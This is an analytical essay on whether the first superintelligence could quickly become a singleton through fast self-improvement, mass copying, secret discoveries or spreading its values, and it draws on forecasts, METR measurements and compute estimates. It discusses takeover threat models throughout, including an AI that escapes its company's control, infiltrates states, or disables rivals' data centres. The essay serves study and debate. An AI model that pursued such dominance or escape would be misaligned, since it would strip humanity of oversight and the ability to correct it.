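# Could the first superintelligence quickly become a singleton by copying itself or spreading its ideas?

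## What a singleton is and how the argument runs

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, which no rival can threaten. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced this meaning in the early 2000s, and the term is now common in debates about the future of artificial intelligence (AI). A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds human performance in nearly all cognitive work. Some writers argue that the first one would soon become a singleton, because software takes minutes to copy and the system's discoveries or values could spread just as fast. Others expect several superintelligences to limit one another's power. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in *The polarity problem*, call a future unipolar if a single superintelligence shapes it and multipolar if several do and none can eliminate the rest.

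The first superintelligence is still hypothetical, but Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported in November that some experts think it could arrive as early as 2027. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecast of AI milestones, uses "superintelligence" only for AI that is "much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks". A system that only matches experts would not qualify, nor would one that beats them in mathematics and programming but not elsewhere.

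### Bostrom's definition

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) says the agency at the top of a singleton must have two powers. It must be able to prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and to exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A company that ran most of the world's businesses would lack the first power if it could not stop a competitor from building an equally strong AI. The owner of an impregnable bunker who governed nothing outside it would lack the second. The size of the domain also matters. On Bostrom's account, a world government on Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach.

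The definition leaves open who holds these powers and what they do with them, so world government in the ordinary sense is only one type of singleton. A world dictatorship would qualify, but so would a democratic world republic whose inhabitants or their representatives could set its goals. A superintelligent machine could be a singleton, and so could an enhanced human mind uploaded to a computer. Bostrom also counts a world with no central office whose agents have all come to share the same values. A singleton doesn't have to run people's lives. It could contain an enormous variety of independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does, and a machine singleton might do so little beyond guaranteeing security that its inhabitants would hardly notice it.

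Bostrom groups such different arrangements under one word because all of them can solve global coordination problems. A singleton can end an arms race that no single participant dares to leave. But the whole civilisation then depends on one decision-maker. Unlike a country with ruinous policies today, a bad singleton would have no neighbours that could overtake it, take in its emigrants or serve as a model for reformers.

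In the AI literature, the usual explanation of how an agent could form a singleton is that it first gains a decisive strategic advantage, a term from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, a summary of the relevant chapter, gives his definition as a level of technological and other advantages "sufficient for complete world domination". Grace treats having such an advantage and using it to form a singleton as separate questions. A common example is the United States in 1945. In the discussion under Grace's summary, one reader suggested that the country's monopoly on atomic bombs might have been enough to dominate the world, had it chosen to attack Soviet cities. Another replied that the Soviet Union had just survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry, and would hardly have collapsed after losing a few more cities. Nobody knows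 who was right, because the United States never tried, so a decisive advantage can be hard to recognise even in hindsight.

### The singleton hypothesis and the stronger claim

Bostrom's singleton hypothesis is that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton. He calls this an open question but thinks it "more likely true than not". Part of his argument is that human societies have grown from bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and now international institutions, a trend that points towards a single top level of organisation. He adds that surveillance, lie detection and AI could make a singleton easier to establish, and that a catastrophe might create demand for one, as the two world wars led to the League of Nations and the United Nations. But some technologies, such as widespread cryptography, would hamper a singleton that relies on strong central control.

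Bostrom's hypothesis doesn't require speed or AI. It would be true if the world's governments federated by treaty in the year 2500. Having no deadline also makes it more likely to be true. The blog post *Paths to singleton* argues that a world of many powers can turn into a singleton, but that a singleton, once established, has the motive and the means to suppress any new rival, so the change goes only one way. If that is correct, even a small yearly chance adds up. At 1 percent a year, the chance that a singleton has formed is about 3 percent after three years, 63 percent after a century and above 99.9 percent after a thousand years. A person could therefore be nearly certain of the hypothesis and still think a singleton very unlikely within a few years of the first superintelligence. The one-way assumption is disputable, however. Every empire so far has broken up, and Bostrom says only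 that a singleton *might* be permanently stable, if surveillance and other security technologies let it head off internal challenges.

The claim that the first superintelligence quickly becomes a singleton is much stronger, because it specifies which agent wins, rules out a long contest among several systems, and sets a deadline. Bostrom made a more modest version of this claim in a 2005 note, calling a singleton a "plausible outcome" where one agency gains a decisive lead through a breakthrough in AI or molecular nanotechnology, since that agency could use its superiority to keep others from catching up. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) reviews the arguments that supporters of single-AI dominance have offered and concludes that none of them makes the outcome certain. That is true, but they could still make it likely, so the useful question is how probable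 each step is.

### What "quickly" can mean

A modern AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights. During training, a program running on many chips adjusts the weights until the model performs well. The finished weights are stored in files, and anyone who has the files and enough hardware can run the model. *Compute* is the field's informal word for that hardware and its processing capacity. A copy is one running instance of the model. A thousand copies can run from the same weights at the same time, each on a different task, if there is enough compute. Duplicating the weights takes very few resources, but every additional running copy occupies chips and draws power. Much of the disagreement about how fast an AI could multiply stems from this difference.

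Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, describes two ways of measuring it. Bostrom uses clock time, with a fast takeoff lasting minutes to days, a moderate one months to years, and a slow one decades to centuries. The AI researcher Paul Christiano uses economic growth, and calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense would mean very fast growth by historical standards, so people who disagree about whether takeoff will be "slow" may expect fairly similar rates of change.

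Takeoff is the period from human-level AI to superintelligence, while the claim about singletons concerns the next period, from superintelligence to supremacy. One period could be much longer than the other. A system could surpass human ability in a week and then remain in a single data centre, outnumbered. Or it could develop over ten years and then, once past some threshold, displace its rivals in a month. But a faster takeoff leaves competitors less time to follow, so it tends to give the first superintelligence a larger lead at the start of the second period.

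For the second clock, "quickly" could mean days, months or a few years, and each reading calls for a different story.

- Within **days**, a superintelligence could use only what already exists. It could copy itself onto computers that are already running, break into networks, or persuade people. It could not build anything large.
- Within **months**, it could redirect existing factories, win contracts and political allies, and put new discoveries to use where these need little new equipment. Published scenarios often work on this scale. *Introducing AI 2027*, a summary of a well-known forecast from April 2025, has AI passing the human level in mid-2027 and reaching superintelligence by early 2028, though those dates belong to the first clock.
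- Within **a few years**, it could add chip plants, power stations and robots, and economic growth would begin to matter more than the copying of files.

These stories differ widely in doubling time, the time a growing quantity takes to double. Growing from a thousand copies to a billion takes about 20 doublings, which is under three weeks if the number of copies doubles every day and about five years if it doubles every three months. A claim that this would happen "quickly" can't be tested against evidence unless it names a period.

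### Tyler's version

The essayist Tim Tyler states the claim plainly in *The Second Superintelligence*. The essay is undated, but he wrote it before 2016, the year by which he expected to see the first trillionaire. His larger subject is whether all life might one day merge into a single cooperative organism, and he considers superintelligent machines the most likely route. He thinks it improbable that superintelligent companies will compete much as companies do now, as some people imagine. He expects that "the first superintelligence will rapidly expand and become ubiquitous", and that by the time a second could appear, the first will have taken its market.

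His economic reason is that information technology tends towards winner-take-all markets. Sellers reach the whole world at once and customers find it costly to switch, so a small early lead can grow into dominance. He expects this pattern to be strongest for superintelligence, because it would be the most valuable software of all. He argues that the owner should protect the lead by keeping the program a trade secret, since a patent would require publishing the invention, while a program that runs on its owner's servers is hard for competitors to copy and for regulators to inspect. He thinks even selling robots would not reveal the secret, because each robot's brain would be small and the maker could obfuscate the code.

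Tyler adds that an agent with goals of its own has a motive to prevent the rise of other superintelligent agents with different goals, because any of them might one day stand in its way. Companies have the same motive and do combine, but he argues that many remain because competition law stops them from combining further. Regulators have managed to enforce that law so far, but they have never faced a superintelligent opponent. He expects government and superintelligence to end up joined in any case, because a system that arises inside a company will sell itself to the state, the state will acquire it, or it will grow strong enough to infiltrate and control the state.

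Tyler allows two exceptions. The first is that two superintelligences might arise at about the same time. He thinks incompatible goals would more likely set them against each other until one eclipsed the other, although two such machines join forces in the film *Colossus: The Forbin Project*. The second is that a university or an open-source project might release the technology to everyone, in which case many superintelligences could appear together and compete for an extended period. He considers both unlikely, partly because building a superintelligence is such a complex problem, and in both cases he still expects a single winner in the end. For these cases, then, he has dropped the claim that one superintelligence would take over quickly, and what remains is close to Bostrom's hypothesis.

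The weakest step in the essay is the expectation that one organisation will get well ahead of its competitors before superintelligence arrives, which the record so far counts against. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, observes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of one another for the last couple of years, and that their products are fairly interchangeable, so customers are not locked in. Tyler takes the difficulty of the problem as a reason to expect a single leader, but so far it has only narrowed the field to a few rich companies. Cotra still takes the danger seriously, for a different reason: if AI comes to speed up AI research enormously, a gap of a few months could become a vast gap in ability. Her argument doesn't need a long lead beforehand, but it depends more on fast improvement afterwards.

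Tyler's premise that the first superintelligence will be everywhere also doesn't establish his conclusion that competing machines will not govern the world. As Grace points out, an AI's instances could together outperform the rest of humanity and still give no one a decisive strategic advantage, because different parties may control different instances. She adds that new technologies usually turn out this way. For example, two governments, a bank and the bank's main competitor could all rent the same model and remain as divided as before.

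More recent versions of the claim often give a company the role that Tyler gave the machine. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reported in October 2026 that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had described to his staff three ways AI development might play out. The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026) describes one in which a single developer is first to build a self-improving AI, grows so rich from it that no competitor can keep up, and then sets out to "melt everyone else's GPUs", the chips on which AI runs. Altman called that outcome terrible. Under Bostrom's definition, the singleton could be either the company commanding the AI or an AI that has escaped the company's control, though a board of directors and an unsupervised machine might pursue quite different goals.

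### The argument as numbered premises

Tyler's reasons, and those of later writers, fit into five premises.

1. **It improves fast.** Once the first superintelligence exists, its abilities keep rising much faster than human researchers alone could raise them.
2. **It multiplies fast.** The number of its copies, and the compute to run them, grows until together they outweigh any rival's workforce.
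3. **Its discoveries stay its own, or others take up its values.** Either competitors fail to learn what it knows, or they come to want what it wants.
4. **Its copies act as one.** They pursue the same goals and do not split into factions or serve different masters.
5. **It wants to exclude rivals, and can do so before they are able to resist.**

Palladium's essay *God Hates Singletons* (2023), which argues against the idea of a singleton, also starts with recursive self-improvement, in which an AI uses each gain in ability to make the next. It lists this as one of two key assumptions.

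The fifth premise depends on both motive and ability, and either could be missing. On motive, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* concedes that power helps with almost any goal but denies that every AI would therefore want power over the world. *Paths to singleton* argues that strong agents today mostly trade with weaker ones, rather than take what they want, because conquest uses a lot of resources and destroys much of the value, since the most useful thing the weaker party has is often its people. These reasons might not apply to an AI far enough above its rivals, which could win with few resources and have no use for the losers' labour. On ability, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes an actor that makes its dominance permanent by using superintelligence to stop all other AI programs, through threats or military force, but this works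 only if nobody else can retaliate.

No version of the argument needs all five premises in full. A superintelligence might become a singleton by copying itself, or it might do so through ideas, either by keeping its discoveries to itself or by spreading its values to everyone else.

| Premise | Copying | Discoveries it keeps | Values it spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Improves fast | Helpful | Essential | Dispensable |
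| 2. Multiplies fast | Essential | Dispensable | Dispensable |
| 3. Keeps discoveries or spreads values | Only the weights must stay secret | Essential (discoveries) | Essential (values) |
| 4. Copies act as one | Essential | Easy with few copies | Other agents must act as one |
| 5. Excludes rivals in time | Essential | Essential | Only against holdouts |

The copying route doesn't require fast improvement if the system starts far enough ahead, because a workforce of fixed ability can still grow in number. It can also work if many of the leader's discoveries leak. A competitor that learns of a better battery or a cleverer proof gains little if it has a thousandth of the leader's compute. A leak of the weights would be more serious because the competitor could then run the same superintelligence. The copies must always act as one, and the more of them there are, the more the argument depends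 on their staying loyal to a single set of goals.

The number of copies matters much less if their discoveries stay secret. A handful of copies that had found a way to disable every other data centre might be enough to form a singleton, and a handful is easier to keep united than a billion. But the secrecy has to be nearly complete, and the copies have to make discoveries faster than rivals can make them independently.

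Unlike the other routes, spreading values wins rivals over, so the superintelligence has little need to defeat them. It could remain a single system of modest size. But unity would be harder to achieve, because agents with separate origins and owners would have to agree closely enough to act as one agency. A superintelligence could also combine the routes, by publishing its moral philosophy while guarding its chip designs. The distinction between copies and ideas may blur as well. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) points out that AIs might exchange weights and other pieces of "mind information" directly, much as bacteria pass genes to their neighbours, so a piece of one system could spread through others without anyone installing a copy of the whole.

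Needing fewer premises can make a route to a singleton more likely to succeed. If each of the five premises has an 80 percent chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are, the full chain has a chance of about 33 percent. A route that needs only three of them, at the same odds, has about 51 percent. But the odds stay the same only if the remaining premises get no harder to meet, and the cases above suggest that they usually do get harder. The odds for each premise also depend heavily on whether the earlier ones are true. An AI that improved a thousandfold in a month would find it easier to acquire compute, stay ahead of leaks and act before anyone could respond. One that improved at the pace of ordinary research would have to achieve each of those things separately, with its competitors watching.

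## How fast the first superintelligence could improve itself

The argument's first premise is that the first superintelligence would keep improving fast. Bostrom's 2014 book puts the question in a simple form. The rate at which a system's intelligence rises equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance:

dI/dt = O / R

Optimization power (O) is the effort that human engineers and the system itself put into making the system more intelligent. Recalcitrance (R) is the system's resistance to improvement, which is high when a lot of effort produces little gain. A more intelligent system can contribute more of the effort, so O tends to rise as the system improves. Whether this leads to runaway improvement depends on how R changes.

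In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, a critique of Bostrom's book, Benthall (2015) considers two cases where effort rises in proportion to intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, the two increases cancel out, and intelligence grows by about the same amount each year. Benthall notes that Bostrom gives no units for any of these quantities, so the formula can't produce a forecast until someone finds a way to measure them.

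### When improvement speeds up

Recent work uses the level of the project's software, A, in place of intelligence. A is roughly how much useful thinking the project gets from a fixed stock of chips. It doubles when better algorithms let the same chips run twice as many copies, or make each copy smarter or faster by an equally useful amount.

Economists who study research use two exponents to describe how such a quantity, A, grows. The first, λ, measures the returns to research effort. Doubling the effort multiplies the pace of progress by 2^λ, which is about 1.5 when λ is 0.6. λ is usually below 1 because people working in parallel duplicate work and wait for one another's results. The second, β, measures how much harder ideas become to find as A grows. Each time A doubles, the pace of progress from the same effort is divided by 2^β.

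While humans do the research, effort grows only as fast as the project can hire. Once AI does it, a doubling of A also doubles the effort, so A itself can stand in for effort in the equation:

growth rate of A ∝ A^λ × A^(−β) = A^(λ−β)

The growth rate is a percentage per month, and ∝ means "is proportional to". If λ exceeds β, the growing workforce of AI researchers more than makes up for the increasing difficulty of the work, and improvement accelerates. If β is larger, improvement continues but slows. Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

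Suppose the first doubling takes four months.

| λ | β | Each doubling takes | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 19% less time than the last | 19 days | about 19 months |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | the same time | 4 months | 40 months |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 23% more time than the last | 26 months | about 10 years |

Ten doublings multiply A by about a thousand. Ideas become harder to find in every row, and a modest difference in how much harder changes the time for ten doublings from a year and a half to a decade. Benthall's case, in which A grows by the same amount each year, is far more pessimistic than the bottom row. In that case β exceeds λ by 1, so each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and ten take 341 years.

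If the exponents in the top row held forever, A would become infinite after about 21 months. Software can't improve infinitely, so at some point β must rise or λ must fall, and the forecast depends on how large A grows before that happens.

### Forethought's estimates

In a 2025 paper from the research organisation Forethought, Eth and Davidson argued that AI research done entirely by AI might accelerate even if the project never acquired another chip. They called this a software intelligence explosion. In a second Forethought paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimated how large it would be. Their scenario begins when a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labour by 900. They hold compute constant from then on and simulate the result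 many times, drawing the parameters from wide ranges.

Davidson and Houlden combine the two exponents into a single number, r, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research input doubles. In the simple model above, r is λ divided by β, so progress accelerates when r is greater than 1. Their median estimate of r is 1.2, in a range from 0.4 to 3.6, and they think there is about a 60 percent chance that progress would accelerate at first.

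They reach an r of 1.2 by adjusting an initial estimate of 1.4, which comes from data on how efficiently computer vision models train. They raise it to 2.8 because efficient training also produces more capable models, and to 4 because developers keep improving models after the main training run. Then they reduce it to 3 because compute for experiments would no longer be growing, to 1.7 because researchers could no longer exploit ever larger hardware, and to 1.2 because returns to research tend to worsen as a field matures. Each step is defensible, but several rest on guesswork, and a further reduction of one fifth would bring r below 1.

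The initial pace may matter as much as r. Davidson and Houlden expect full automation to make software progress 2 to 32 times faster than in recent years, with a median of 8. They take the recent doubling time to be three months, so at the median the first doubling would take about 11 days, rather than the four months assumed in the table. The ten doublings would then take less than eight weeks in the top row and about 11 months in the bottom row. A project could therefore improve its software a thousandfold within a year even if every doubling took longer than the last.

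Davidson and Houlden estimate a 60 percent chance of more than three years of AI progress happening in less than one year, and a 20 percent chance of more than ten. They put the chance of three years' progress within four months at about 40 percent. A year of progress here means a year of overall progress at recent rates, half of which they attribute to software and half to compute. For scale, about three years separated GPT-2 from ChatGPT, and another three separated ChatGPT from o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. They don't expect 30 years of progress in one year without a fundamentally new approach to AI. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact figures. Their estimates are cautious in one respect, because they hold compute constant and a real project would keep buying chips.

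### Would experiments run short of compute?

The main objection is that ideas need testing. A training method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, and often the only way to find out is to try it. If a project's research labour grows 900-fold while its chips stay the same, each hour of research has a nine-hundredth as much compute for experiments as before.

Davidson and Houlden build a mild form of this limit into their equations. They treat research effort as a blend of labour and compute, with an exponent α for labour's share. If compute is fixed, progress accelerates only when λ × α exceeds β. Their median for α is 0.5, which would reduce the 0.6 in the top row of the table to 0.3. That equals β, so progress no longer accelerates, and the ten doublings take 40 months instead of 19.

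Under their blend, additional labour can still make up for missing compute indefinitely, though at a worsening rate. On a stricter view, more researchers add nothing once every chip is running the best available experiment, and progress slows to the pace at which the project acquires chips. Erdil and Barnett, whom Davidson and Houlden cite as sceptics, doubt that an explosion would last beyond a tenfold improvement in algorithms.

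One reply is that researchers with unlimited time would waste much less compute, because they could catch bugs before a run starts, test more ideas at small scale and stop failing runs early. In a survey for the AI 2027 scenario, AI researchers expected that having a tenth of their compute would slow their progress by only about 40 percent. From this and a few other assumptions, AI 2027 estimates that 900 times the labour would make software progress 21 times faster. A simpler calculation by Davidson and Houlden gives 15 times. In both estimates, most of the additional labour is still lost to the shortage of chips. But the survey covered only a cut to a tenth of the usual compute, and nobody has worked with a nine-hundredth, so the strict view could still be correct at that extreme.

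As a second reply, Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that AI has recently added a lot of research labour at one leading company, and that progress there has roughly doubled in speed even though growth in compute has not accelerated. On the strict view, the extra labour should have made little difference. He thinks this rules out a bottleneck that is already binding, but he still finds a later one plausible. He also suggests that many algorithmic advances may emerge only when researchers train at a new, larger scale. If so, a project with fixed compute would run out of them however many AI researchers it had.

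### AI research in 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *When AI builds itself*, an essay about AI that could design and develop its own successor without human help. The essay says "we are not there yet" and that such recursive self-improvement is not inevitable, but that it could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. Scientific American reported that Claude was by then writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged into its systems, up from low single digits before early 2025. Anthropic's engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as they had between 2021 and 2025. Jack Clark, who co-wrote the essay, told Axios that he expected AI progress to speed up in the coming years.

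Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, noted that the essay appeared a week after the company filed for a stock market listing, and that some observers suspected hype. A larger problem is that code is only one ingredient of research. One commenter on a post about the eightfold figure, written by Thomas Kwa of the evaluation organisation METR, argued that if engineers used to spend half their time on other tasks, and every piece of code still requires the same amount of those tasks, then even instant coding could only double their output. An eightfold increase must therefore mean either that much of the new code adds little or that AI has sped up the other tasks as well.

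METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewing employees and studying internal data. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times, and it guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. This is the best evidence so far that the feedback loop has begun, but outsiders can check only part of it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

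The public evidence comes from an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index rose 1.9 times as fast as before for Anthropic's models, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR gives two possible reasons for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the 1.9 figure too high, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

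Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a doubling in the pace of AI progress implies a much larger increase in research labour. AI models improve through better algorithms and more training compute. If algorithms alone account for the acceleration, they must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If these matter equally and experiments have not sped up, labour must have risen by a factor of roughly four to nine, the square of that speedup. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra estimates a factor of about ten, with wide uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally estimate a factor of 12.

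It is as if every researcher had ten days to work in each calendar day, but the company moved only twice as fast. The comparison supports both sides of the argument about compute. AI can already speed up research a good deal without faster growth in the number of chips, but most of the additional effort is already lost to other limits.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gives a smaller but cleaner measurement. Two researchers randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and gave everyone eight hours to make the same model-training script run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. This speed-up of 1.8 times is the gain from one model to a later one, so the gain over working without AI would presumably be larger. But the task had a fixed goal and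 a score that a computer could check, and much research has neither.

Current models still do badly on less well-defined work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) tested public models on tasks relevant to AI research, including some that call for judgement. The models had to design new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than humans at grading philosophical arguments. In November, the research group Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that no model met the standard it expects of its staff on any of the tasks it took from its own work.

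These failures are compatible with METR's estimate of doubled progress, since a model can save a researcher a lot of time without being able to replace one. They matter more for the growth model, which applies only once AI does the research. Until then, people must choose the directions and judge the results, and the time they have for this limits how fast the research can go. Developers have made models good at coding and mathematics partly by training them on problems whose answers a computer can check. Nobody can check a choice of research direction that quickly, so models' judgement might improve more slowly than their coding did.

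### When superintelligence might arrive

Forecasters have nevertheless moved their dates earlier. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) presents the AI Futures Project's revised forecast, published five days after METR's report. Its main milestone is a superhuman AI researcher, roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Before the update, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected this sooner than anyone else on the team, gave it a 50 percent chance of happening before 2029. All the team members now think it will likely happen in 2027, unless governments or companies deliberately slow development. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will surpass top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, a milestone slightly short of superintelligence.

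The team used several methods to estimate when the superhuman researcher will arrive. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gives the second half of 2027, and extrapolating from Anthropic employees' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up gives mid-2028. The team's full model, restricted to simulated futures that match METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027. Most of the methods rely on METR's report or on data from Anthropic, so the agreement among these dates is weaker evidence than it would be if the methods were independent. If METR's figure of about two is too high, several of the dates will be too early.

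The size of the revision is also a reason to trust the model less. In August, even on Kokotajlo's assumptions, the model put the chance of an acceleration as large as the one the team now infers at less than 4 percent. Some earlier evidence suggested slower progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to 75 percent. But cautious forecasts have recently been less accurate than optimistic ones. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the past 18 months and found that expert forecasters, AI researchers and the public had nearly all expected slower progress than occurred. The leaders of AI companies had been a little too optimistic, as events they expected within six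 months typically took between six and 18 months.

Davidson takes METR's report as strong evidence that full automation of AI research is near, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating until superintelligence. Whether it would, he says, "could go either way". He expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times faster even without further acceleration.

### How much room would be left

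All of this evidence comes from systems below superintelligence, while the premise concerns what happens after a system reaches it. The first superintelligence would have better researchers than any project has now, but many of the good ideas would already have been used.

Benthall thinks self-improvement has tight limits. He focuses on prediction because a system that plans, hacks or persuades must predict how the world will respond, and he considers four ways it could predict better. It could calculate more accurately, but only until its calculations were perfectly accurate. It could calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware. It couldn't rationally improve the assumptions it held before seeing any data, because it would need data to know which assumptions were better. It could collect more data, but only by interacting with the world, and rewriting its own code wouldn't speed that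 up. He concludes that self-improvement through algorithms alone would stall, though he says his case is "not a decisive argument".

His limits are real, but the forecast depends on how far away they are, which he doesn't estimate. A system that eventually faces these limits could start out a million times less efficient than the best possible one. AI software has also kept improving quickly since he wrote, largely through better ways of learning from data, which his model of an ideal reasoner takes as given. His point about data holds up better. An AI can generate data for improving at AI research by running experiments, but those need compute. To master biology, it must also wait for cells to grow.

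Davidson and Houlden estimate that after full automation, software could become between a million and ten quadrillion (10^16) times more efficient before reaching its limits, which is equivalent to 6 to 16 years of AI progress at recent rates. They compare the compute needed to train an AI researcher with the much smaller amount a human brain uses in decades of learning, then allow for the brain's own inefficiencies, such as how little of a person's life goes into studying their profession. They describe this estimate as their most uncertain parameter.

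The same paper contains a rough estimate of how much of that distance lies below superintelligence. AI that far outclasses the best human AI researchers might be about six years of progress beyond full automation, and AI that is superintelligent in every field perhaps another four. That total of ten years is near the middle of the range for the limit itself. If both estimates are about right, most of the software explosion would be over by the time the first superintelligence existed, and its own improvements would come more and more slowly. If the limit is at the upper end of the range, it would still have six years' worth of progress ahead, or another millionfold gain in efficiency. It might also discover a kind of AI to which none of these estimates apply. Otherwise, a superintelligence close to the limits of its software could improve much further only with more or better chips.

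## How many copies it could run, and on whose computers

More chips could also run more copies, and the argument's second premise is that the superintelligence would multiply fast. The number of copies it could run depends on how much compute is available and how much each copy needs.

### Why a training cluster can run so many copies

Language models process text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. Running a model takes roughly two arithmetic operations per token for every weight it uses. Training takes about three times as many, because it also involves calculating how to adjust the weights. But training takes far more computation than running one copy mainly because it involves so many tokens. Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3 on about 15 trillion. A single copy processing 40 tokens a second, several times faster than people read, would take almost 12,000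 years to process that many. To finish training within months, developers spread the work over tens of thousands of chips, which can run copies of the finished model when training ends.

The number of copies follows from a simple division:

copies = available compute / compute per copy

In *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, the pseudonymous blogger devrandom (2024) estimated how many copies of the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 could run on the cluster Meta used for training. The cluster had about 24,000 H100s, which were then Nvidia's leading AI chips. One H100 can produce about 2,000 tokens a second by serving many requests at once. If each copy produces 40 tokens a second, one chip can run 50 copies and the cluster can run about 1.2 million.

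The post assumes that the ratio would be similar for human-level AI, so a developer would have about a million copies on the day training finished. One reader pointed out that developers train larger models on more data, which would raise the ratio further. Another thought that, so far, a hundred thousand copies of GPT-4 together could not match a far more advanced model. That doubt matters less here, because each copy would already be superintelligent. But extra copies help mainly with work that can be done in parallel, and do little for a problem whose steps must be done in order.

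### Thousands, millions or billions

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy argued, in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, that whoever created the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. Joe Carlsmith, in a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, thought that 10^15 operations a second was more likely than not enough to match the human brain, given the right software. If each copy needs that much, one way to reach Karnofsky's number is to assume a training run of 10^31 operations, which would be enough to run about 320 million copies for a year. GPT-4's training run used about 2 × 10^25 operations, enough to run fewer than 700 copies for a year.

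Estimates for a particular year can be much lower or much higher, depending on how much computation each copy needs. Suppose the largest training run of 2030 takes 1.9 × 10^29 operations, about 9,000 times as many as GPT-4's, and lasts 100 days. The chips must then perform about 2.2 × 10^22 operations a second. The table shows how many copies they could run under three assumptions. The top and bottom rows treat 13 tokens a second as equivalent to one person, a generous allowance for everything a person reads, says, writes and thinks.

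| Compute needed per copy | Copies in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Rises in proportion to training compute, starting from GPT-3 | about 8,000 |
| Matches the human brain, at 10^15 operations a second | about 22 million |
| Stays the same as for GPT-4 | about 6 billion |

In the top row, the price of each token rises in proportion to the training budget, so the number of copies never grows. The bottom row starts from a rough estimate of ChatGPT's output in 2024, about 9 million tokens a second, or the equivalent of 675,000 people. Multiplying that by 9,000 gives about 6 billion. Prices gave the bottom row some support, since by mid-2024 OpenAI was charging less for GPT-4 than it had charged for GPT-3 at its release. But newer models often reason at length before they answer. If a copy needed a thousand times as many tokens as a person to do the same job, the 6 billion would shrink to 6 million.

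Epoch AI instead started from existing hardware to estimate how many human-equivalent "digital workers" OpenAI could deploy in 2025, counting only tasks GPT-5 could do. It estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s for running models. It used this figure and the volume of ChatGPT messages to estimate GPT-5's output at about 19 trillion tokens a day.

Converting tokens into workers was harder. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours gets through about 240,000 tokens. If GPT-5's tokens accomplished as much as a person's, OpenAI would have had 80 million workers. On a set of software tasks, however, GPT-5 needed between 100,000 and a million tokens to do an hour of human work, which implies 2.4 million to 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two methods and got a median of 7 million workers, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 400,000 to around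 300 million. When it divided the same compute by Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computing power, it got only about 100,000 workers.

The estimate for the same chips in the same year therefore ranges from 100,000 workers to 80 million, depending only on what counts as one worker. Different dates widen the range further, since Karnofsky had a future training run in mind and Epoch's count covers the hardware one company had in 2025.

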